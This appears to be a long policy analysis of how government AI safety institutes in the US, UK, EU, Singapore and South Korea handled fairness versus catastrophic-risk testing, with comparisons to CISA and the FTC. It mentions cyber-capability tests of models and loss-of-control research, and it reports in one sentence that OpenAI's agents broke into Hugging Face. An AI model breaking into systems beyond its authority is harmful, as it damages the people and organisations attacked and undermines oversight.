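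In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department gave no reason beyond wanting to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributed the decision partly to hostility towards the company.

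The two versions are compatible, because the department's gives no explanation. The timing supports the Post's account, since Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. But Christiano's link to Anthropic didn't end his career at the institute. He had been a trustee of the body that helps oversee the company until he joined in April 2024. A director is a more visible appointment than a head of research, and the White House may not have checked less senior staff.

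Fall resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. The difficult period before his resignation included the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that the institute seems to have tested the model involved only days before the model went offline, and that the results had little influence on the decision. White House officials, cabinet secretaries and business leaders with access to the president had more influence.

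A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always intended to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In April, however, the department had introduced him as the next director without publicly mentioning an interim role. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in early November Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was still doing both jobs, according to ABC News. Fall gave no public reason for leaving, so his departure is poor evidence for any theory of the institute's troubles.

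### Losing the lead on cyber tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. It created a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

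The institute had been testing models for cyber capabilities since 2024, so the order gave part of its job to others. A week later the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order had given a new group work that the institute already did.

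The White House finished the resulting testing framework on time, in early August. It covers only hacking ability, and participation is voluntary for companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The institute was not among the agencies participating in Gold Eagle, a separate White House clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models (The National CIO Review, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*).

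These events fit Tirole's warning about agencies that take on politically contested issues, though unexpectedly the contested issue was catastrophic-risk testing. Fairness had left the institute's mandate by then, and the testing had become important enough that more powerful officials wanted to control it.

### What the institute stopped publishing

NIST lists several releases after June, including work on three Chinese models and the draft guidance on measuring uplift, so publication did not stop as completely as the Associated Press's November report implied.

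These releases are detailed. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, the institute judged the Chinese model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Six days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a joint test with the UK institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Testers told the model to attack a simulated corporate network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

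These reports cover American models mainly as a comparison for Chinese ones. NIST's list includes no separate evaluation of an American model since the joint test of o1 in December 2024, about 18 months before the order to stop publishing. Much of the institute's work was already out of public view. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

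The propaganda tests may have been the clearest loss after June. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the institute no longer published its findings on content manipulation by Chinese models. The administration had asked for those findings a year earlier, so a task that suited its politics was no safer than the others.

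Secrecy about dangerous capabilities can be justified, since a full account of how a model breaks into networks might help attackers. But this reason doesn't apply well to propaganda tests, or to simply disclosing that the institute has tested a model. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about new testing agreements with three companies.

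### A third name and an informal boss

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute became CAISSI. NIST's page repeats the June 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the previous renaming, this one had nothing to do with the institute's mandate.

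NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated the next day, describes a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST. It lists six teams, none of them hiring, on subjects such as cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent security.

The formal line of authority no longer fully describes who oversees the institute. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. In November the Associated Press described the institute as also answering informally to a White House office, without identifying the office. Some people saw an advantage in this, since an institute closer to the president could become more prominent and might get more money. But its reports would carry less weight with anyone who distrusts the president.

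### What the institute gained

The institute also made some gains under its narrower mandate. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and raising the number of participating developers from two to five. Companies often give the institute versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings. NIST also has an arrangement to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for government use.

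Agreements on this scale would have been hard to reach with a body that the companies expected to publish embarrassing audits, which is a point in favour of separation. But Anthropic and OpenAI signed the original agreements in August 2024, while the institute was still part of Biden's joint programme, and Google and Microsoft had joined the consortium that year. The broad mandate evidently didn't deter developers, so the later growth may be due more to the increasing power of their models.

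Support in Congress widened as well. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in June to let the institute keep working and publish its research where possible. He praised its reports on Chinese models and called its experts a trusted resource for American companies. In August Khanna, who has little in common with Budd politically, asked Lutnick to justify removing the directors and limiting publishing. By then a House committee had voted unanimously for a bill to establish the institute in law. OpenAI asked for more money and support for the institute.

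None of these supporters could appoint a director or restore the reports. Budd wrote to the officials who had been running AI policy, and the institute continued to publish mainly on Chinese models.

Their support had not produced much money either. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, and the institute still receives $10 million a year. Transformer estimated its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that it can spread over two years. The Associated Press put the institute's regular budget at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's, while Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the $15 million. These comparisons imply similar totals for the UK institute, about $80 million and just under $90 million.

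Removing fairness from its mandate therefore did not change the institute's funding. If legislators had been withholding money because they feared funding "woke AI", the budget should have risen after June 2025.

### Three explanations

The institute's troubles may have come from its association with fairness work, its association with Biden, or the administration's dislike of any oversight of AI companies. Each explanation fits some events better than others.

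| Event | Fairness work | Association with Biden | Resistance to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence from the Paris summit and threatened cuts, early 2025 | Possible | Fits well | Fits |
| New consortium agreement, March 2025 | Fits well | Fits partly | Explains the loss of "AI safety" |
| Renaming and new tasks, June 2025 | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits well |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits partly, through Anthropic |
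| Order to stop publishing, June 2026 | Doesn't fit | Fits weakly | Fits partly |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Renaming to CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn 2026 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits partly |
| Budget of $10 million, 2024 to 2026 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits partly |

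Fairness best explains the changes to the March 2025 agreement. NIST removed particular subjects from the text, though the administration could have cancelled the consortium or renamed it and left the text alone. The White House later did the same to the risk framework. Such detailed editing suggests that officials cared about the content and weren't only erasing a predecessor's work.

The reported reasons for the institute's later problems were Anthropic, secrecy and a contest over who should run the tests, and none of the accounts mentions fairness. Supporters of the fairness explanation could argue that the fairness work hurt the institute even after it ended, because someone who had learned in 2024 to think of the institute as "woke" might still have distrusted it in 2026. But if that distrust had been strong, the administration would hardly have made the institute the companies' main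 contact in government, expanded its testing agreements and given it seventeen tasks under the Action Plan.

The association with Biden explains the institute's dangerous first months under Trump. It was barely a year old and had no statute, and the new president had promised to repeal the executive order behind it. The evidence is less clear on whether the link to Biden or the link to fairness did the damage, because almost all of Biden's AI policies involved fairness. Two other Biden policies help a little. The Trump administration cancelled his January 2025 rule on exports of AI chips, which had nothing to do with fairness, so having been Biden's idea was enough to endanger a policy. But it kept and later expanded the TRAINS taskforce, which the institute had set up in November 2024 to coordinate national-security testing, so a Biden creation could survive if the new administration found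 it useful.

This explanation becomes weaker over time. Burns was the Trump administration's own choice as director, and CAISI was its own name for the institute.

Resistance to oversight explains the removal of "safety", the reliance on voluntary agreements and perhaps the small budget. It fits early 2025 particularly well, when officials talked about freeing innovators from regulation, but it can't by itself explain 2026, when the administration intervened in AI companies' decisions more than Biden had. According to Semafor, it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to approved users. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described the administration's approach to regulation as contradictory.

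Some of the president's allies wanted more regulation, too. In a Reuters interview carried by The Jerusalem Post, his former adviser Steve Bannon called the White House's efforts inadequate and said that companies and government staff were too close. He thought the country needed at least a basic regulatory framework.

A modified version of the third explanation is more plausible. The administration accepted testing and sometimes even strict controls, but resisted oversight it didn't direct. This fits the classified process under the NSA, the end of most public reporting and the request to report informally to the White House. It also fits the removal of Burns, whom officials may have seen as loyal to a company they were fighting. Rivalry may have contributed too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent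 over AI policy. A small institute deep inside the Commerce Department was badly placed to win such a contest.

The institute's place in the Commerce Department creates another problem, unrelated to fairness. The department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing that might delay a product. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute to the Energy, State or Defense Department for that reason. In Biber's terms, safety testing could be the secondary goal that the department neglects.

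The institute's history therefore gives the erosion hypothesis only limited support. The new administration removed the joint programme's fairness work within months but kept the catastrophic-risk tests, which the strongest form of the hypothesis would not have predicted.

Officials could easily separate fairness from catastrophic-risk testing because the institute had never employed a fairness team. If its staff, budget and published reports had combined the two, separating them would have been harder, and an unfriendly administration might have closed the institute instead. A combined institute might also have had more defenders. In early 2025 its fate depended mostly on a few officials at the Commerce Department and the White House, and civil rights organisations had no programme of their own inside it to protect.

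## Institutes in Britain and other countries

The US institute lost its link to fairness work under a president who had campaigned against it. Britain's centre-left Labour government made a similar cut, though Britain had seen no campaign against "woke AI" on the American scale. In February 2025, seven months after Labour won the general election, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the UK institute would leave work on bias to others.

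### What the UK institute promised in 2023

Britain's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 out of the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the AI Safety Institute, listed four areas for early tests in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Testers would measure how far models could help people do harm (for instance with weapons or cybercrime), how well developers' safeguards held up, and whether models could escape human control. The fourth area, "societal impacts", covered biased output, systemic discrimination, privacy, manipulation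 and effects on democracy. DSIT expected to do some of the societal testing after a model's release, because testers would need usage data and incident reports.

Officials defended this breadth. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the AI safety summit that Britain hosted that month, told a House of Commons committee that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, since he expected such systems to spread through social and economic life. This is hard to reconcile with Alondra Nelson's complaint in 2024 that the UK institute was narrowing the meaning of AI safety, though she may have meant its practice rather than its founding documents.

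### The renaming

Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle's promise that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute was already doing little work on bias.

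The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is wrong about the 2023 plans, which covered discrimination. It may be close to right about how staff spent their time, because the other three areas all concerned dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or loss of control. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had even invited grant applications on societal risks, such as AI reinforcing bias in transport or emergency services.

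Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, that the change matched what the public expected of such a body and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) described the institute's work as not centred on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". American critics of disparate-impact testing object to that kind of decision too, but they call fairness testing illegitimate, whereas Kyle argued only for a division of labour. He kept the catastrophic-risk work intact and warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

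At the same time, the institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Like discrimination, these are present harms to identifiable people. Kyle had therefore kept present harms in the institute's remit, but had replaced a disputed one with others that no party defends.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, which is a version of the legitimacy argument for bundling. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the government risked leaving decisions about training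 data to the most powerful internet platforms.

The research group AI Now expressed unease about the UK institute's closer ties to the Ministry of Defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, complained that the institute's focus was already too narrow. Its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations adopt the technology. A wider mandate doesn't have to include fairness, and some who wanted one cared mainly about growth.

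### Where the fairness work went

The two places Kyle named were the department's work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that paid four projects a little over £465,000 in total. The competition ended in March 2025, the month after his letter, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025).

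One of the four projects tested general-purpose models on hiring, much like the example at the start of this reference. Coefficient Systems, a software company, had nine language models rank CVs that were nearly identical apart from the applicant's name, and repeated the ranking 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias, but which groups they favoured depended on the job. One model tended to favour Black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software post.

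The company compared models by their average disparate impact ratios, and averages can hide disparities that favor different groups for different jobs. If a model shortlists Group B at 0.6 times Group A's rate for one job and at 1.4 times for another, its average ratio is 1.0, the same as that of a model that shortlists both groups at equal rates. Yet the model fails the American four-fifths rule on both jobs, because Group A's rate for the second job is only 1/1.4, or 0.71, of Group B's. A fairness tester has to choose which jobs to examine and how to combine the results, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

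DSIT also found that purely technical fixes for bias may breach British equality law, because favouring a disadvantaged group can count as positive discrimination. Britain has a legal counterpart to the American argument over the four-fifths rule, but it is less partisan.

The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had supported the challenge, still enforce data protection and equality law. Britain's general policy since 2022 has been to let existing regulators deal with AI where people use it. An employer with a biased screening tool still has to answer to these regulators. But Britain lost the plan for a central team to test leading models for discrimination with the same early access it had for weapons tests. In his letter and statement, Kyle did not name a body to do this testing. Meyer asked the government who would monitor AI bias, but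 it had not replied by the time his article appeared.

Grants for all four projects totalled about 0.7 percent of the institute's later annual budget. Separation kept the catastrophic-risk programme out of an argument about fairness, but the fairness programme did not get its own equivalent institution.

### The institute after the change

By its own accounts, the AI Security Institute grew from just over 30 technical staff early on to more than 100 by mid-2026, when it had £66 million a year. It also had access to leading models before release and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate laboratory on AI and biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

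The new name is unlikely to explain all of this. The models became much more capable over the same period, and a government worried about cyberattacks might have paid for an institute that also had a small fairness team.

The AI Security Institute's research areas now include alignment, control and models' ability to copy themselves, although Meyer thought in 2025 that it no longer seemed to be working on AI that escapes control. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects. It also kept some social research. According to the institute, one team studies how AI could influence people's views, and its experiments on persuasion appeared in *Science*. The 2023 list of societal impacts had included both manipulation and discrimination, so ministers did not remove every social topic.

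The institute has also published more. Its first public overview, in December 2025, covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The AI Security Institute lists two studies of biological AI tools that it released in October 2026. One found that removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data works as a safeguard, though further training can undo it.

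Changes in government and in its own leadership did the institute little visible harm. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and merged the institute's parent department with the business department (Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026)). In August Henry de Zoete, who had helped set the institute up under the Conservatives, became its director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). He replaced an interim director who was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ.

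In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks of AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Five months earlier, American officials had reportedly told their own institute to stop publishing reviews.

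Britain's institute is good evidence that a testing body can drop fairness and thrive. It is weaker evidence on whether fairness groups would have been useful allies, because the institute never needed their votes. It is a directorate of a government department, so a minister could change its remit in a speech. A prime minister with a majority also doesn't have to assemble a new coalition for each budget, whereas supporters of a testing body in Congress often would.

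### One law in the European Union

The European Union (EU) placed fairness and catastrophic risk in a single statute, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Both parts can apply to the earlier example of an employer who uses a language model to sort job applications. The Act classes hiring software as "high-risk", so its provider must examine the training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. If training the underlying model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Enforcement is split between national authorities, which supervise the hiring tool, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model.

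The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered hiring, credit and policing but had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those after ChatGPT appeared, so the fairness rules came first, the reverse of the order American campaigners usually imagine. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers, and for some weeks the whole law looked at risk. The rules on advanced models came closer than any others to sinking it.

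After a compromise, the European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states approved it unanimously. No American bill that combines the two subjects has had a margin close to that. But the Act also bans some uses of AI outright and offers help to small companies, so the vote doesn't show how many members wanted either kind of testing for its own sake.

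### Discrimination in the code of practice

The Act left the detailed duties for powerful models to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission and took comments from about a thousand participants. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, persuasion and automated AI research. In the third draft, in March 2025, they moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that developers could consider.

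There was a legal case for the move. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can reject Group B's applications as easily as the newest one. The Act also regulates hiring software separately. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. Scale also matters, because an applicant rejected by one employer's biased screen can apply elsewhere, but thousands of employers relying on the same model may all reject the same person.

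Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that the drafters were making optional something the legislators had agreed on. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the drafting process because it thought the code did too little about threats to reliable information. Meta and Google, by contrast, complained that the drafts imposed burdens beyond the Act, although most of their complaint concerned copyright and outside testing, and little of it concerned discrimination.

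The final code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code includes non-discrimination among the examples to consider. Each developer can therefore decide whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

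Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused. xAI, the company behind the Colorado lawsuit, signed only the chapter on safety and security. This is slight evidence that xAI would not have signed that chapter if it had included a compulsory discrimination test. But xAI rejected the copyright and transparency chapters, so it might have had other reasons to stay out.

The rest of the fairness half was then delayed. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to those dates in May 2026. The duties on powerful models, by contrast, have applied since August 2025.

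The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the standards companies need to comply with them were not ready. Large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked for a two-year pause. The delay was not aimed at fairness alone, since the high-risk category includes software that runs power and water supplies. Still, including catastrophic-risk duties in the same law did not protect the weaker fairness rules from delay, and the trouble over hiring rules did not delay the catastrophic-risk duties.

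### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore kept a broader programme. In 2024 it designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, and IMDA, the government's technology and media regulator, runs public tests alongside it. Late that year IMDA brought together specialists from nine Asian countries to test four language models, including versions of Claude and Llama, for cultural bias. Participants worked in English and in their own languages, since a model that avoids an American stereotype may still repeat a Malay or Korean one. The institute has also led joint tests with other countries' institutes to see whether AI agents leak private data or assist fraud.

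No public quarrel between fairness and catastrophic-risk advocates seems to have followed. This is weak evidence about bundling, because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959 and a government programme there faces little organised opposition. Bias testing also serves a national purpose, since Singapore is multilingual and foreign developers may neglect its languages. IMDA could present the testing as a check on whether imported products work, an argument that would be harder for an American agency to make about American models.

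South Korea is a better test of the politics of a combined mandate. Its AI Basic Act sets safety duties for developers of the most powerful models and duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, and it gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis. The National Assembly was bitterly divided when it passed the act by 260 votes to 1 in December 2024, within weeks of the president declaring martial law and being impeached.

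The Korean Act combines fairness and safety more loosely than it appears to. It asks providers of high-impact systems to try to assess the effects on people's basic rights, which is much weaker than requiring them to measure selection rates. The fairness and safety provisions both took effect in January 2026, and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. Such a mild fairness clause threatens few companies, and neither main party had made opposing it part of the party's identity.

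| | How the two kinds of work were combined | Fairness by late 2026 | Catastrophic risk by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One presidential order, mostly separate staff | Removed from the institute's programme | Kept, with less published |
| Britain | One institute | Left to regulators and small programmes | Larger budget and staff |
| European Union | One statute, separate enforcers | Optional in the code; hiring rules postponed | Duties in force |
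| Singapore | Cooperating public bodies | Bias tests alongside the institute | Mostly research and joint tests |
| South Korea | One statute | Mild duties in force, fines on hold | Duties in force, fines on hold |

### Parties or Washington?

The European and Korean laws passed easily, so bundling alone doesn't seem to break coalitions. Polarisation alone doesn't explain the American trouble either, given the Korean vote. The outcome seems to depend on whether a party has taken up hostility to AI fairness rules as a cause, which matches the swing members in the voting model.

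Fairness lost ground in Britain and the EU without a partisan campaign like the one in the United States. As in California, fairness rules reach far more businesses than catastrophic-risk rules do, and ministers find a test for bioweapons easier to explain than a test for fairness. Fairness campaigners who join a combined programme can reasonably fear that officials will narrow it later, even under a friendly government.

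The renaming may instead have been a response to American politics. Kyle announced it three days after Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which referred to inclusive AI. Meyer thought the renaming looked like part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump. If so, Britain's case isn't independent evidence about bundling, because the American dispute would have caused both changes.

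Some details fit this account poorly. The US institute kept its old name until June 2025, so Kyle could only have been anticipating what Washington would want. He kept the warning about models escaping human control, a risk the Trump administration soon left out of its own list of tasks. He also told Parliament that Britain would test models from any country, which included American as well as Chinese ones. The government said it declined to sign in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address hard questions about national security.

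Unfinished standards and lobbying by companies offer a domestic explanation for the European delay, though American officials were pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules at the same time. American influence can't be ruled out in either case, and measuring it would require evidence of what ministers discussed in private.

Most of the leading models that foreign institutes want to test before release are American. Britain's early access depends on agreements with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the US government has already restricted foreigners' use of some Anthropic models. A British or European body that published discrimination audits of those models could anger the US government and lose the access it needs to test for weapons risks, even if every party at home supported both kinds of testing.

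## Older agencies whose missions widened

No government AI institute is much more than three years old, but several older American agencies have taken on disputed work and come under attack for it. The same five questions apply to each: what its core mission was, what it added, who mobilised against it, what happened to its budget and powers, and whether the core work survived.

### CISA and false claims about elections

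Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 to defend federal networks and help operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure protect themselves. Voting machines and election software count as critical infrastructure, so election security was part of its core mission.

The added work concerned public statements about elections. In 2018 the homeland security secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, set up a task force on foreign influence, and CISA began alerting social media companies to false claims about voting, according to HSToday's *OIG*. CISA's 2020 web page *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force* described the aim as building resilience to foreign campaigns. But that year CISA also helped state and local officials report misinformation about the election and Covid-19 to the companies, as Cybersecurity Dive recounts, and some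 of the people posting it were American voters. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) described disinformation as coming from "both foreign and domestic sources" and criticised the department for lacking a unified strategy against it.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, put the programme's cost at $2 million in 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026). That is less than a tenth of one percent of CISA's budget of about $3 billion. Thompson added that congressional Republicans had originally asked for the work.

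Opposition to CISA began with President Trump, who in November 2020 fired its director, Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of that month's election. CISA had run a "Rumor Control" website that rebutted claims of a stolen election, ProPublica reported. In June 2023 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee called the agency "the nerve center" of federal censorship, according to *Conservatives are increasingly knives out for the nation's top cyber agency*. Three months later Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, proposed cutting its budget by a quarter. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that 109 House Republicans, about half the total, voted against the cut.

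By then CISA had stopped passing posts to the platforms, the practice that angered conservatives most. An audit found that it had not done so during the 2022 elections, CyberScoop reported. In 2025 the new administration still closed the entire election security team, including staff who worked on voting systems. The administration's first budget request would have cut CISA by $491 million, or 17 percent, and cited censorship as a reason, according to Cybersecurity Dive. MeriTalk's *Noem Sheds Little Light on Proposed $491M of CISA Cuts* reported that Andrew Garbarino, a Republican subcommittee chairman, could trace only $20 million of the proposed cut to election security. He asked the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to explain the other $471 million and learned little.

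Congress softened the cuts. House appropriators voted for a reduction of 4.6 percent, MeriTalk reported. Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) describes a later bill that would give CISA $2.6 billion, including $39.6 million for election security, and require it to keep enough staff for its legal duties. But the president controlled hiring, and CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce. The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA* reported that the agency had about 2,200 staff in June 2026 and that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, thought it needed around 2,800. In its 2027 budget request, the administration proposed cutting up to another $707 million and again promised to return CISA to its "core mission" and end programmes that the agency had already closed.

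CISA's core work survived, but it was weakened at a bad time. CISA did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the Treasury took the lead on sharing information about software vulnerabilities that AI finds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some Republicans who had voted to cut CISA asked to rebuild it, according to Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security announced Republican legislation to strengthen the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity work. But some election officials told DiMolfetta (2026), for *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, that federal help had returned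 too late, after staff cuts had damaged working relationships.

This case best supports the erosion hypothesis. Opponents used a $2 million programme to justify cutting a $3 billion security agency, three years after the agency had stopped the most disputed part of the work. The case also supports the idea, raised earlier about the US institute, that a bad association can outlast the work that caused it.

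Two things weaken the case. The administration cut staff across the government in 2025, so CISA would probably have lost people anyway. Trump's grievance also began with CISA's judgement about the security of the 2020 vote, which was part of its core work. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with Krebs's statement. Even without a programme on misinformation, CISA would have had to say whether anyone had hacked the election.

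### The FTC and children's advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004), written by the then head of its consumer protection bureau, notes the agency's long history of protecting children from misleading marketing. In 1978, the FTC went further by proposing industry-wide rules to restrict television advertising to children, using a rulemaking power that Congress had confirmed in 1975.

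One option was to ban all advertisements on programmes for children under eight, and advertisements for the sugary products most harmful to teeth on programmes for children under 12. Pertschuk chaired the commission at the time, and his *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981) takes its title from a hostile Washington Post editorial. The editorial agreed with the goal of reducing the sugar children eat but objected to the means, which it said would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalled in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that people later called it the most radical initiative any agency had conceived.

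Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the plan, partly on free-speech grounds. They had allies with quite different complaints. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, described how business groups that the commission had investigated over various issues all targeted it where it was vulnerable, in a bill that Congress had to pass to renew its funding authority for three years. Funeral directors, insurers, the bodies that set product standards, and companies whose trademarks were at risk of becoming generic words all wanted relief. Congress let the commission's funding lapse, and it briefly closed in the spring of 1980.

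The U.S. Congress's *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* gave several industries relief from the commission. The commission could no longer ban children's advertising by rule on the ground that it was "unfair", and it could study the insurance industry only if Congress asked. Congress could also block any new rule by a vote of both houses. GAO (1982), the audit office of Congress, found that only two final rules had gone through this review by July 1982. Congress had blocked one of them, which would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects. The Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983, but the limit on children's advertising is still law.

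The commission dropped the children's plan in 1981. Its core work on competition and deception survived, but with a narrower idea of what counts as unfair. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott attributed that narrower idea to a "chastened" commission.

The FTC faced a danger that CISA did not, because industries that might each have been too weak to change the law alone could do so together, through the same logrolling that helps sponsors build a bundled mandate. When an agency deals with many industries, each of its opponents has more potential allies, even if no single part of its work is very unpopular. But the commission had dealt with many industries for decades without this reaction. It came under attack only after it began writing ambitious rules for several of them at once, when Congress was turning against regulation generally.

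### AHCPR and back pain

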